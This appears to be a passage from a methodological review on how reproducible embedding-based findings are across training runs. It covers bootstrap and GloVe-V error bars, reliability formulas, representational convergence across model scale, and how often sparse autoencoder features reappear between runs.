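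Researchers can also read an interval directly from the sorted results. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) describes a 90% interval that runs from the second smallest to the second largest of 20 bootstrap values, and a 95% interval that runs between the same ranks of 40 values. These intervals are somewhat too narrow. On average, a new bootstrap run would fall inside the first interval 17 times in 21, or 81% of the time, and inside the second 90% of the time. An interval from the smallest to the largest of 20 values would also contain about 90% of new runs.

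Drawing documents with replacement is hard with a very large corpus, because the computer would have to hold the whole corpus in memory. *Artificial mental phenomena* (2019) avoided this for 32 GloVe models trained on Wikipedia by reading the text line by line and repeating each line a random number of times, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 37% of lines then drop out, 37% appear once and the rest appear at least twice, which closely matches an ordinary bootstrap.

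### How many runs are enough?

In the measurement model described earlier, a single run has a reliability of ρ₁ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), with τ² for the target values and σ² for the noise. Averaging K runs doesn't change the target values. If the noise is independent between runs, its variance falls to σ²/K, so the reliability of the mean is

ρ_K = τ² / (τ² + σ²/K)

Multiplying the top and bottom by K and then dividing both by τ² + σ² gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

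ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

If a single run has a reliability of 0.6, averaging five runs gives 3.0/3.4 = 0.88 and averaging six gives 3.6/4.0 = 0.90. The last column of the table comes from solving the formula for K.

| Reliability of one run | Mean of 2 runs | Mean of 5 runs | Mean of 10 runs | Runs needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 21 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 6 |
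| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

The gender bias scores that Tang and Jiang measured in BERT correlated at about 0.60 between runs, so reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take averaging over about six copies of BERT. Li and Ni used eight seeds to estimate the reliability of two measures of how hard an image is for a classifier to learn. The first, based on the size of the prediction error early in training, had a single-run reliability of 0.58 and would need seven runs to reach 0.90. The second, based on how much the predicted probability of the right class fluctuates during training, had a single-run reliability of 0.84 and would need two.

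Determining the sign of a single score near zero may take many more runs. Suppose the average score of "journalist" over all possible runs is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. With six runs, the standard error is 0.012, which is larger than the average score itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 36 runs.

### Correcting for noise instead of averaging

Noise pulls correlations towards zero. A researcher who can't do more runs may try to correct for this with Spearman's 1904 formula, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If bias scores with a reliability of 0.6 correlate at 0.50 with employment statistics, and the statistics contain no noise, the corrected correlation is 0.50/√0.6 ≈ 0.65.

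The correction can fail badly when the reliabilities are rough estimates. Li and Ni applied it to their two difficulty measures within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using two training runs. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. This happened because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, which made the divisor tiny.

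They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In simulations with 500 items, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. But where noise was the biggest problem, with 50 items or fewer and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule resulted in no correction at least 84% of the time.

Two measures taken from the same run may also share that run's noise, which can make them seem more closely related than they are. The errors in the two difficulty measures correlated at 0.28 within a run. Li and Ni avoid this problem by taking each measure from a different run. The same precaution makes sense for two bias scores that both use the vector for "she".

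### The Multi-Bootstrap

A bias test has a limited number of test items as well as a limited number of runs. The Winogender test of Sellam and colleagues covers 60 occupations, and another 60 might have given a different score. Their Multi-Bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from both sources together:

1. Put the results in a table with a row for each test item and a column for each run.
2. Draw as many runs as there are, with replacement. Five runs might become 1, 3, 3, 4, 5.
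3. Draw as many items as there are, also with replacement, and use the same items for every run.
4. Compute the score of each drawn run on the drawn items, and average over the runs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (they used 1,000) and measure the spread of the averages.

None of this requires new training, which makes the method attractive when each run is expensive.

To compare two training methods, the researcher computes the difference between them in every repetition. The share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign serves as a p-value. If each model from one method is a modified copy of a model from the other, the researcher should draw the same runs for both, which removes the variation that the two versions share. If the models have nothing in common, the researcher should draw the runs separately.

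The gender bias experiment shows why both sources matter. The team trained existing copies of BERT further on text with swapped pronouns, and also trained 25 new copies on such text from the start. The new copies had an average bias score of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the copies trained further.

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
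| Runs and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the runs would have shown a clear benefit from starting over. That conclusion holds for these 60 occupations, but the evidence that it extends to others is weak.

Sellam and colleagues proved that the method works for scores that are averages over items, such as accuracy, when the numbers of runs and items are both large. The proof doesn't cover their main example, a bias score, because that score is a correlation. They conjecture that the result extends to many other scores.

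With few runs, the method tends to understate the uncertainty. With three, the bootstrap's standard error for variation between runs is on average about 18% too small, and one draw in nine consists of a single run repeated three times. With only one run, there is no variation between runs to resample. When one of two models being compared has only one run, Sellam and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the model with several runs and reporting where the single run falls within it.

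The same table could hold word embedding results, with a row for each target word in a bias test. Intervals computed from it would then also account for the choice of target words, provided the researcher can reasonably treat them as a sample from a larger set.

### GloVe-V: error bars from a single run

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) introduced GloVe-V, a method that estimates the uncertainty of each word's vector from one trained GloVe model. This is possible because part of GloVe's training problem is an ordinary regression.

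As described earlier, GloVe fits the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts:

log Xᵢⱼ ≈ wᵢ · cⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ

Suppose training has finished and all the context vectors cⱼ and constants stay fixed. Finding the vector wᵢ for one word, say "doctor", is then a weighted linear regression. Each context word that occurs near "doctor" is one observation, its context vector supplies the predictors, and the D coordinates of wᵢ are the coefficients. The textbook formula for the uncertainty of regression coefficients gives

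Cov(wᵢ) = σᵢ² [sum over j of f(Xᵢⱼ) cⱼcⱼᵀ]⁻¹

The error variance σᵢ² comes from how badly the vector fits the counts:

σᵢ² = [sum over j of f(Xᵢⱼ)(log Xᵢⱼ − aᵢ − bⱼ − wᵢ · cⱼ)²] / (nᵢ − D)

Here nᵢ is the number of different context words that occur near word i, and f is GloVe's usual weight for a count. More data reduces the standard deviation, as a one-dimensional example shows. If every context word has weight 1 and vector (2), the sum in the first formula is 40 for ten context words and 4,000 for a thousand. With an error variance of 0.4, the standard deviation of the word's single coordinate falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

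### From vectors to cosines

To find the uncertainty of a cosine, Vallebueno and colleagues use the delta method, which approximates the cosine by a straight line near its estimated value. For words u and v,

variance of cos(u, v) ≈ gᵤᵀ Cov(u) gᵤ + gᵥᵀ Cov(v) gᵥ, where gᵤ = (v/|v| − cos(u, v) u/|u|) / |u|

and gᵥ is the same expression with u and v exchanged. The vector gᵤ records how fast the cosine changes as u moves in each direction.

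In the first example in this reference, "frog" is at (4, 3) and "toad" is at (6, 8), so gᵤ is (−0.034, 0.045) and gᵥ is (0.022, −0.017). If every coordinate has an independent standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of the cosine is 0.04 × (0.0031 + 0.0008) = 0.00016, and its standard deviation is about 0.0125. The 95% interval around the cosine of 0.96 runs from about 0.935 to 0.985, which includes the cosine of 0.94 for "newt". But to test whether "toad" is really closer to "frog" than "newt" is, the researcher needs the uncertainty of the difference between the two cosines, because both depend on the vector for "frog".

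For quantities without a convenient derivative, the researcher can draw random vectors from each word's estimated distribution and recompute the quantity each time. This still takes far less computation than retraining.

### The neighbours of "doctor" and three bias tests

Vallebueno and colleagues trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on American texts from 1900 to 1999 and ranked healthcare occupations by their cosine similarity to "doctor". The top three occupations were not statistically distinguishable from one another, and neither were the fourth to tenth. For example, the difference between "surgeon" and "dentist" had a p-value of 0.10.

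They also compared three WEAT tests of gender bias. The effect size was higher for the career/family test than for the mathematics/arts and science/arts tests, but only the difference from mathematics/arts was significant (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.11 for science/arts). A single set of effect sizes would have suggested a definite order among the tests.

Another test measured whether Asian surnames lay closer than white surnames to words such as "devious" and "bizarre". Researchers often drop rare surnames because their vectors are noisy. In this corpus, using only the most frequent surnames exaggerated the bias, probably because many of them belong to historical figures such as Mao. With GloVe-V, the team could keep the rare names and include their greater uncertainty in a single interval. When the team repeated the test for each decade, the changes over time were not significant. They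 suggest checking whether time trends reported in earlier work are significant.

### How GloVe-V compares with resampling documents

Vallebueno and colleagues also trained 100 GloVe models on bootstrap samples of the same texts. Each model took about 40 minutes to train on 48 processor cores, or about 67 hours in total. For 1,600 random word pairs, the standard errors from GloVe-V depended more strongly on word frequency than those from the bootstrap.

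Either bootstrapping or GloVe-V can give the larger error. A rare word that many documents use in the same way has similar counts in every bootstrap sample, so its bootstrap error is small. GloVe-V can give it a large error because the word has few context words and the model may fit them poorly. For a word that is very common in a few documents, the GloVe-V error is small but the bootstrap error is large, since many bootstrap samples omit most of those documents.

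The team prefers GloVe-V for significance tests because GloVe models word co-occurrences rather than documents, and recommends the bootstrap for checking how much a result depends on particular texts. This advice suits claims about a fixed corpus, but claims about the people who wrote it still require resampling documents. GloVe-V's regression also treats the errors for different context words as independent, although one long document can change many related counts together.

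### What fixed context vectors leave out

GloVe-V describes a hypothetical repetition in which a word's co-occurrence counts vary while the context vectors stay the same. Retraining on the same corpus with a new seed leaves the counts unchanged but may change all the vectors.

A second run could differ from the first by one of the stretches that leave GloVe's objective unchanged. Every σᵢ² would then be the same in both runs. GloVe-V would give covariances that fit the second run's geometry, but the first run's intervals would not account for the stretch. With enough text, the intervals could become extremely narrow around cosines that differ between runs.

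There is some evidence that this affects frequent words most. GloVe-V's variances fall smoothly as words become more frequent, but Rettenmeier found that variation between GloVe runs on the same documents hardly depends on frequency. GloVe-V intervals for common words are therefore probably too narrow to predict the result of another run. Vallebueno and colleagues did not compare their intervals with runs that differed only in the seed. A researcher could do so by training a second model and counting how many of its cosines fall within the first model's intervals, allowing for the second model's own uncertainty.

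Other restrictions are practical. The main formula works only for words that have more context words than the vectors have dimensions. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, 96% of words met this condition with 50 dimensions but only 36% with 300. The researcher also needs the original table of counts. The method covers only the word vectors wᵢ, while the original GloVe software adds each word's context vector to its word vector at the end. The team tried a different method for skip-gram, but the estimated uncertainty of rare words barely changed from its starting value during training.

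### When the mean describes no actual run

Suppose half of all runs give two words a cosine similarity of 0.2 and the other half give 0.6. The mean is 0.4, but no run gives a value close to it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found tasks on which some seeds succeed and others fail, with few results in between. It recommends reporting the probability of success separately from the performance of the successful runs. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP models to judge whether objects are the same or different, using five seeds for each configuration. In the two configurations that generalised best, most seeds did well on all three tests with unfamiliar images, but one or two did much worse on all three. All seeds started from the same weights, so only the order of the training examples could have caused the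 split.

The small image classifiers of Nielsen and colleagues split similarly, though in how they arranged classes rather than in accuracy. "Airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in five networks out of ten, so an average distance between them would mix two different arrangements.

Averaging seems to be safer for static embeddings. Rettenmeier examined 10,000 random word pairs over 128 runs of word2vec, GloVe and fastText, and for nearly all pairs the cosines were consistent with a normal distribution. A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so a pair's mean cosine usually describes a typical run. This is less certain for language models, which few people have trained enough times to check.

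Plotting the individual runs reveals separate groups only if there are enough runs. If a fifth of all runs belong to a second group, a sample of five runs will include none from that group 33% of the time, and a sample of ten will include none 11% of the time.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging removes only errors that differ between runs. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements, even after controlling for the number of meanings a word has. They traced the effect to how often words occur in the training data. BERT models retrained on the same text would probably share this error, so averaging them would give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. The frequency effect that Valentini and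 colleagues found in static embeddings remains after averaging for the same reason.

The Spearman–Brown formula cannot warn of such errors, because it counts whatever the runs have in common as signal.

### Cost and current practice

Training twenty GloVe models of the size that Vallebueno and colleagues used would take about 13 hours on their workstation. Training the six copies of BERT needed for a reliability of 0.90 in the example above would take 27 days on 16 chips at the speed that Sellam and colleagues report, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Researchers can use released collections such as the MultiBERTs instead of training their own copies, but only to study the same model and training data.

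Most studies report a single run. According to Vallebueno and colleagues, the vast majority of word embedding applications give only point estimates, even for small corpora. Some studies use a permutation test on the word lists, which holds the vectors fixed.

When studies do report error bars, these often reflect different sources of variation for different models. *Context Matters* (2019), which compares embeddings with human judgements of similarity, averaged cosines over ten word2vec models. For BERT it also averaged ten "models", but each was an average over 100 pairs of embeddings from the same trained network. The BERT error bars therefore don't reflect any variation from retraining.

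Practice had not changed much by 2026. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) compares sentence embeddings for finding reused passages in a Latin text. It gives bootstrap intervals over the test sentences for nearly every model, but retrains only one, with three seeds. The standard deviations between seeds, from 0.013 to 0.029, were about as large as the half-widths of the 95% intervals. A half-width is about two standard errors, so training may have added more uncertainty than the choice of test sentences did.

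The retrained model led the next best by 0.13 on one measure of retrieval, where its standard deviation between seeds was 0.029. On a measure of detection, the gap between it and another model was 0.03, and its standard deviation was 0.013. If the other model varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. The standard deviations are also very rough estimates, because they come from three seeds. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

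## Whether larger models settle on the same geometry

Most of the evidence so far comes from static embeddings and small networks, and people who work with large language models might hope that the problem fades with scale. The argument for this has two premises: models converge on shared representations (embeddings, here) as they become more capable, and they come to share the geometry that people interpret, such as neighbour lists and distances. If both are true, retraining a capable enough model would reproduce nearly all the interpretations of its embeddings.

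### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A well-known form of the first premise is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that networks converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in objectives, training data and modality (images or text, for example).

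Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using images with captions. If a vision model places a photograph of a lighthouse close to one of a harbour, the test is whether a language model given only the captions also places those two captions close together. They found that this agreement grew with the capability of the models.

Shi and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is stronger than this evidence supports. In the hypothesis, idealised learners all have the same distances between items, while the evidence only concerns which items are neighbours. The second premise depends on this difference.

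### Two measures of agreement

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. For n items, subtract the average vector in each space, so that both spaces are centred on zero, and compute the dot product of every pair of items. CKA is the cosine between the two resulting lists of numbers:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of items i and j in the first space and Lᵢⱼ is their dot product in the second. It is 1 if the spaces differ only by a rotation, a reflection or uniform scaling.

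The mutual nearest neighbours score is the neighbour overlap averaged over all items. It ignores how far away the neighbours are.

The two measures can disagree. Put four items at the corners of a rectangle, (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and compare this space with a copy whose second axis is stretched:

| Stretch | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 1 |
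| 3 | 0.62 | 0 |

The smaller stretch lowers CKA but leaves every item's nearest neighbour unchanged. The larger one gives every item a new nearest neighbour, yet CKA remains far above zero.

### The "Aristotelian" re-analysis

A CKA of 0.62 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated spaces would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance level rises with model size.

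CKA between two unrelated spaces rises with width, the number of dimensions. If both spaces contain only independent random noise in d dimensions, CKA over n items is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192. The chance level of mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among the same 1,024 items.

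The second reason is that larger models often have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs of layers to compare, while two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the highest score that arises by chance will usually be higher for the deeper models.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibrating the score:

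1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions at random, with the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and find the threshold that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold.

An observed score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

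They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with text from Wikipedia. CKA correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a similarity score based on Procrustes alignment, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on close pairs showed no agreement between the models after calibration, which suggests that they place the same items close together but at different distances.

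Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhood relationships. In their analysis, the growth of global similarity with capability largely disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 remained.

Shi and colleagues (October 2026) argue that the calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose the raw score rises from 0.60 in a small model to 0.65 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The calibrated score then falls from 0.20 to 0.125. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, instead of searching for the best pair, calibrated CKA still tended to rise with the size of the language model. Whether global geometry converges is therefore an open question.

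### Relations converge more than distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) raised a different objection. Mutual nearest neighbours and CKA differ in two ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and considers only which items are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical values.

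They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the shortest possible total length of links and no loops. For items at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, the links are 0–1, 1–5 and 5–6. The measure is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the share generally grew with model size, much as neighbour agreement did.

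You and colleagues then required distances to agree as well. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that is 1 if its rescaled distance is the same in both models and falls as the two distances diverge. A setting called τ controls how strict the comparison is.

| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Local agreement that remains | Global agreement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
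| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The first two rows are roughly what one would expect if the distances typically differed by 10% to 20%. The decline alone is weak evidence because the weights can only reduce a score. The stronger evidence is that agreement grew less with model size under stricter requirements, at both the local and the global scale. Using cosine similarity instead of distance also weakened agreement.

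The evidence for global relations is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the example above, these links are 0–1 and 5–6, and only 1–5 reflects the wider arrangement. In the vision and language models they studied, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The models shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but no trend with model size has been established.

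### What this implies for neighbour lists and bias scores

These results support relying on neighbour lists more than on scores that depend on exact distances, but they do not show that a list of ten words would stay the same if the model changed. Two unrelated lists of ten, drawn from 1,023 candidates, share 0.1 items on average, so lists that share a single item are far above chance even though the other nine differ.

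Agreement between models also depends on how many items the neighbours are drawn from. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items, but the closest 1% of a 100,000-word vocabulary is 1,000 words. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement falls sharply on larger sets of items if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Shi and colleagues, who re-examined that work, attribute at least part of the drop to the shorter distances that a fixed number of neighbours covers in a larger set. In some of their tests, agreement stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. These results support readings such as "these words are all about medicine" more than claims about which ten words are closest to "doctor".

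Bias scores have less support. An effect size depends on cosine values, where agreement between models is weakest. With one gender pair, the sign of a score depends only on whether "he" or "she" is closer to "physics". But if neither word is a close neighbour of "physics", agreement between models on close neighbours doesn't show that they also agree on which of the two words is closer.

Models can also agree for reasons other than what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and reports that randomly initialised models were more similar to each other than trained models were. Part of the similarity must therefore come from the shared architecture. Shuffling the items would not necessarily correct for this, because two sentences with many words in common may get similar vectors even in untrained networks.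 *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also do not agree on what the models are converging to.

### Different models and repeated runs

The studies of the Platonic hypothesis compare models that differ in architecture, training data and often modality. Repeated runs of one model share all of these, so they may agree much more closely than a vision model and a language model. Strong agreement between different models would suggest that a model's geometry survives retraining, but researchers can infer little about retraining from weak agreement.

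Shi and colleagues also analysed repeated training in two simple kinds of model. The first, a linear autoencoder, compresses its input and reconstructs it. Many stretched versions of its embeddings allow equally good reconstructions, and Shi and colleagues prove that the training procedure determines whether runs end up with the same distances between embeddings. The second, a small contrastive model, learns to tell matching pairs of items from mismatched ones. With enough data, two such models trained with different contrastive objectives produce distances in the same order but of different sizes. However, several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the proofs' assumptions.

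The PolyPythias models of van der Wal and colleagues allow a more direct comparison of repeated training runs of language models. They come in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The seed determined both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches.

Models trained with different seeds generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often gave different answers to individual questions. Agreement between seeds, measured with kappa, settled at about 0.5, which would mean that two runs gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions if the models chose each of four options equally often. Larger models were not always more stable. The only two runs with unusually poor accuracy were at the largest size, where the training loss had suddenly spiked.

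Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to read seven kinds of information from the embeddings, including part of speech and sentiment. The probes' results developed similarly across seeds, and the researchers conclude that the representations remain similar. But stretching an embedding space can change its cosines while still letting a probe recover the same information. Their one geometric measure, the angle between the directions the probes use, compares successive stages of the same run rather than different runs.

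### When predictions converge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to study how closely the models' predictions agree. They computed the KL divergence between the probabilities that two runs assign to the next token, averaged over 4,662 tokens of text. Agreement went through four phases:

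| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally probable |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How frequent each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | To use the context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | To use longer contexts better |

In the smallest models, agreement hardly recovered in the last phase and ended close to where it had started.

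Models' predictions can improve while growing further apart from each other, as they did in the third phase. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. Early in training, both runs give the first word a probability of 90%. Later, one run gives it 70% and the other 30%. The KL divergence from the true probabilities has fallen from 0.51 to 0.09 for both runs, but the divergence between the runs has risen from 0 to 0.34.

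This is the best support here for the claim that scale reduces differences between runs, but the largest model has less than 1% of the parameters of the 72-billion-parameter models mentioned above. If both studies number the seeds the same way, one of that model's five runs is also one of the two that had a loss spike, which may have hidden some of the agreement. Fehlauer and colleagues measured predictions, which can be similar even when the embeddings differ, as the rearranged clusters showed earlier.

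### Ten seeds, several geometries

In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained small networks to add numbers, starting from unusually small random weights, and directly examined the embedding vector of each number. The tasks were ordinary addition and modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock.

Early in training, the embeddings reflected the simplest statistics of the data, which were how often each answer occurred with each number. More complex structure emerged later, and its form depended on the seed. Ten runs that differed only in seed ended with visibly different geometries in both tasks.

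Yao and colleagues explain the differences by frequencies. In an idealised version with N numbers, a run with frequency k places the number j on a circle at the angle 360° × kj/N. Here is what happens to the neighbours of 3 when there are eleven numbers, from 0 to 10:

| Frequency | Nearest neighbours of 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 8 and 9 |
| 3 | 7 and 10 |

Each circle gives every number its own position, so all three contain the same information. Plotted without labels, they would look the same. Yet their neighbour lists do not overlap, and the CKA between any two is 0. The real embeddings were less tidy, but the best-matching frequency still varied from seed to seed.

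This result also limits the earlier argument that small, balanced starting values lead every run to the same cosines. That argument applied to models that factorise a table, but these networks are nonlinear. The networks are also far simpler than language models, and numbers on a circle have a symmetry that most words lack. The word "nurse" probably cannot trade places with "carpenter" as easily as 4 can with 8. The experiment shows that identical training conditions do not guarantee the same geometry, but it does not test whether the differences shrink in larger models.

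### Agreement on average and disagreement about one word

Even if average agreement rises with scale, the embedding of the word a researcher cares about may still change between runs. Suppose two runs give identical embeddings to 999 of their 1,000 shared words but place the remaining word in unrelated positions. If the vectors have similar lengths and point in varied directions, CKA is still about 0.998. The average overlap between lists of ten neighbours is about 0.997, because the word's own list changes completely and about twenty other lists change by one word each. Both scores are nearly perfect, yet every statement about that word's neighbours is wrong in one of the runs.

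The differences may also be concentrated in certain kinds of words. If 90% of words have an overlap of 0.87 and the other 10% have an overlap of 0.17, the average is 0.80.

Fehlauer and colleagues found this kind of unevenness in predictions. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their agreement on rare tokens was lower at the end of training than at the start. Average agreement over running text gives most weight to common tokens, so it can improve mainly because the runs agree on words like "the". People who interpret embeddings usually ask about nouns and adjectives, and often about rare names.

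A general agreement score therefore cannot replace checking the word itself. The PolyPythias models are public, so a researcher could compute the neighbours of "journalist" in all ten runs at each size and see whether the lists agree more at 410 million parameters than at 14 million. This is harder for larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the checkpoints were not public when they wrote.

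## Whether named directions and features reappear

People who study language models often interpret directions rather than neighbours. If a model's internal vectors shift the same way whenever a text contains a percent sign, a researcher may name that direction "percentages". A common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned directions, called features. For an internal vector h, it computes coefficients z and a reconstruction ĥ:

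z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training brings the reconstruction ĥ close to h, while σ sets most of the coefficients to zero and the rest to positive numbers. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest coefficients. Each feature has a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the reconstruction, and an encoder direction (a row of W), which determines when the feature is active. Together, the features form a dictionary, which usually has many more features than h has dimensions.

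### Retraining the tool or the model

A named feature depends on how both the language model and the SAE were trained. A researcher can retrain only the SAE, or retrain the language model and look for the feature in the new one.

Retraining only the SAE tests whether a feature belongs to this particular model. Both SAEs receive the same vectors, so any disagreement comes from the SAEs themselves. It does not show whether another run of the language model would develop the feature too. Testing a claim such as "models trained this way represent percentages as a direction" requires retraining the language model, which takes far more compute, and then training a new SAE on it. Most of the evidence about SAE features comes from retraining only the SAE.

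### Matching features between two dictionaries

Like the dimensions of separately trained spaces, SAE features come in an arbitrary order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine. Here are invented cosines between two features from each run:

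| | Run 2, feature P | Run 2, feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, feature A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Run 1, feature B | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The best one-to-one matching assigns A to P and B to Q, for a total of 1.10. With a threshold of 0.7, only A counts as reappearing. If each feature could take its closest counterpart, A and B would both match P and both would count.

In practice this choice has made little difference. Requiring the encoder directions to agree as well can matter much more. Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same feature and both cosines are at least 0.7. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared the criteria on SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of features had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% met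 the stricter definition.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°. Unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never come that close, so a match is good evidence that two features are related, but weaker evidence that they are the same. Raising the threshold lowers the number of matches by an amount that depends on how many cosines lie near it. Paulo and Belrose found that most pairs had either a clearly high or a clearly low cosine.

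### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42%, even though they had seen the same data in the same order. Among nine SAEs they trained, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

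A larger share of features reappears when the dictionary is smaller. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), two SAEs trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini shared 91.8% of their features when each had 512, 87.0% when each had 4,096 and 54.5% when each had 32,768. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a dictionary of 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of the features matched.

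Two other studies required a feature to reappear in several runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs per setting in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

| Study | Model | Features | Requirement (cosines of about 0.7 or more) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
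| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B | 15 | One-to-one match | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | One-to-one match, decoder only | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | One-to-one match, decoder only | 87.0% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
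| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | One-to-one match, decoder only | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | One-to-one match, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | One-to-one match, encoder and decoder | 30% |

The table's rows differ in model and criterion as well as dictionary size, so the table alone can't show the effect of size. But Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries even when they kept the model and criterion the same. In the Gemini experiment, the largest dictionary also allowed 64 active features per text instead of 32. More active features usually reduce agreement, so size may not explain the whole drop to 54.5%.

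As the Gemini dictionaries grew, the number of matching features rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856, but the share of features that matched fell. A feature picked at random from a larger dictionary is therefore less likely to be reproducible.

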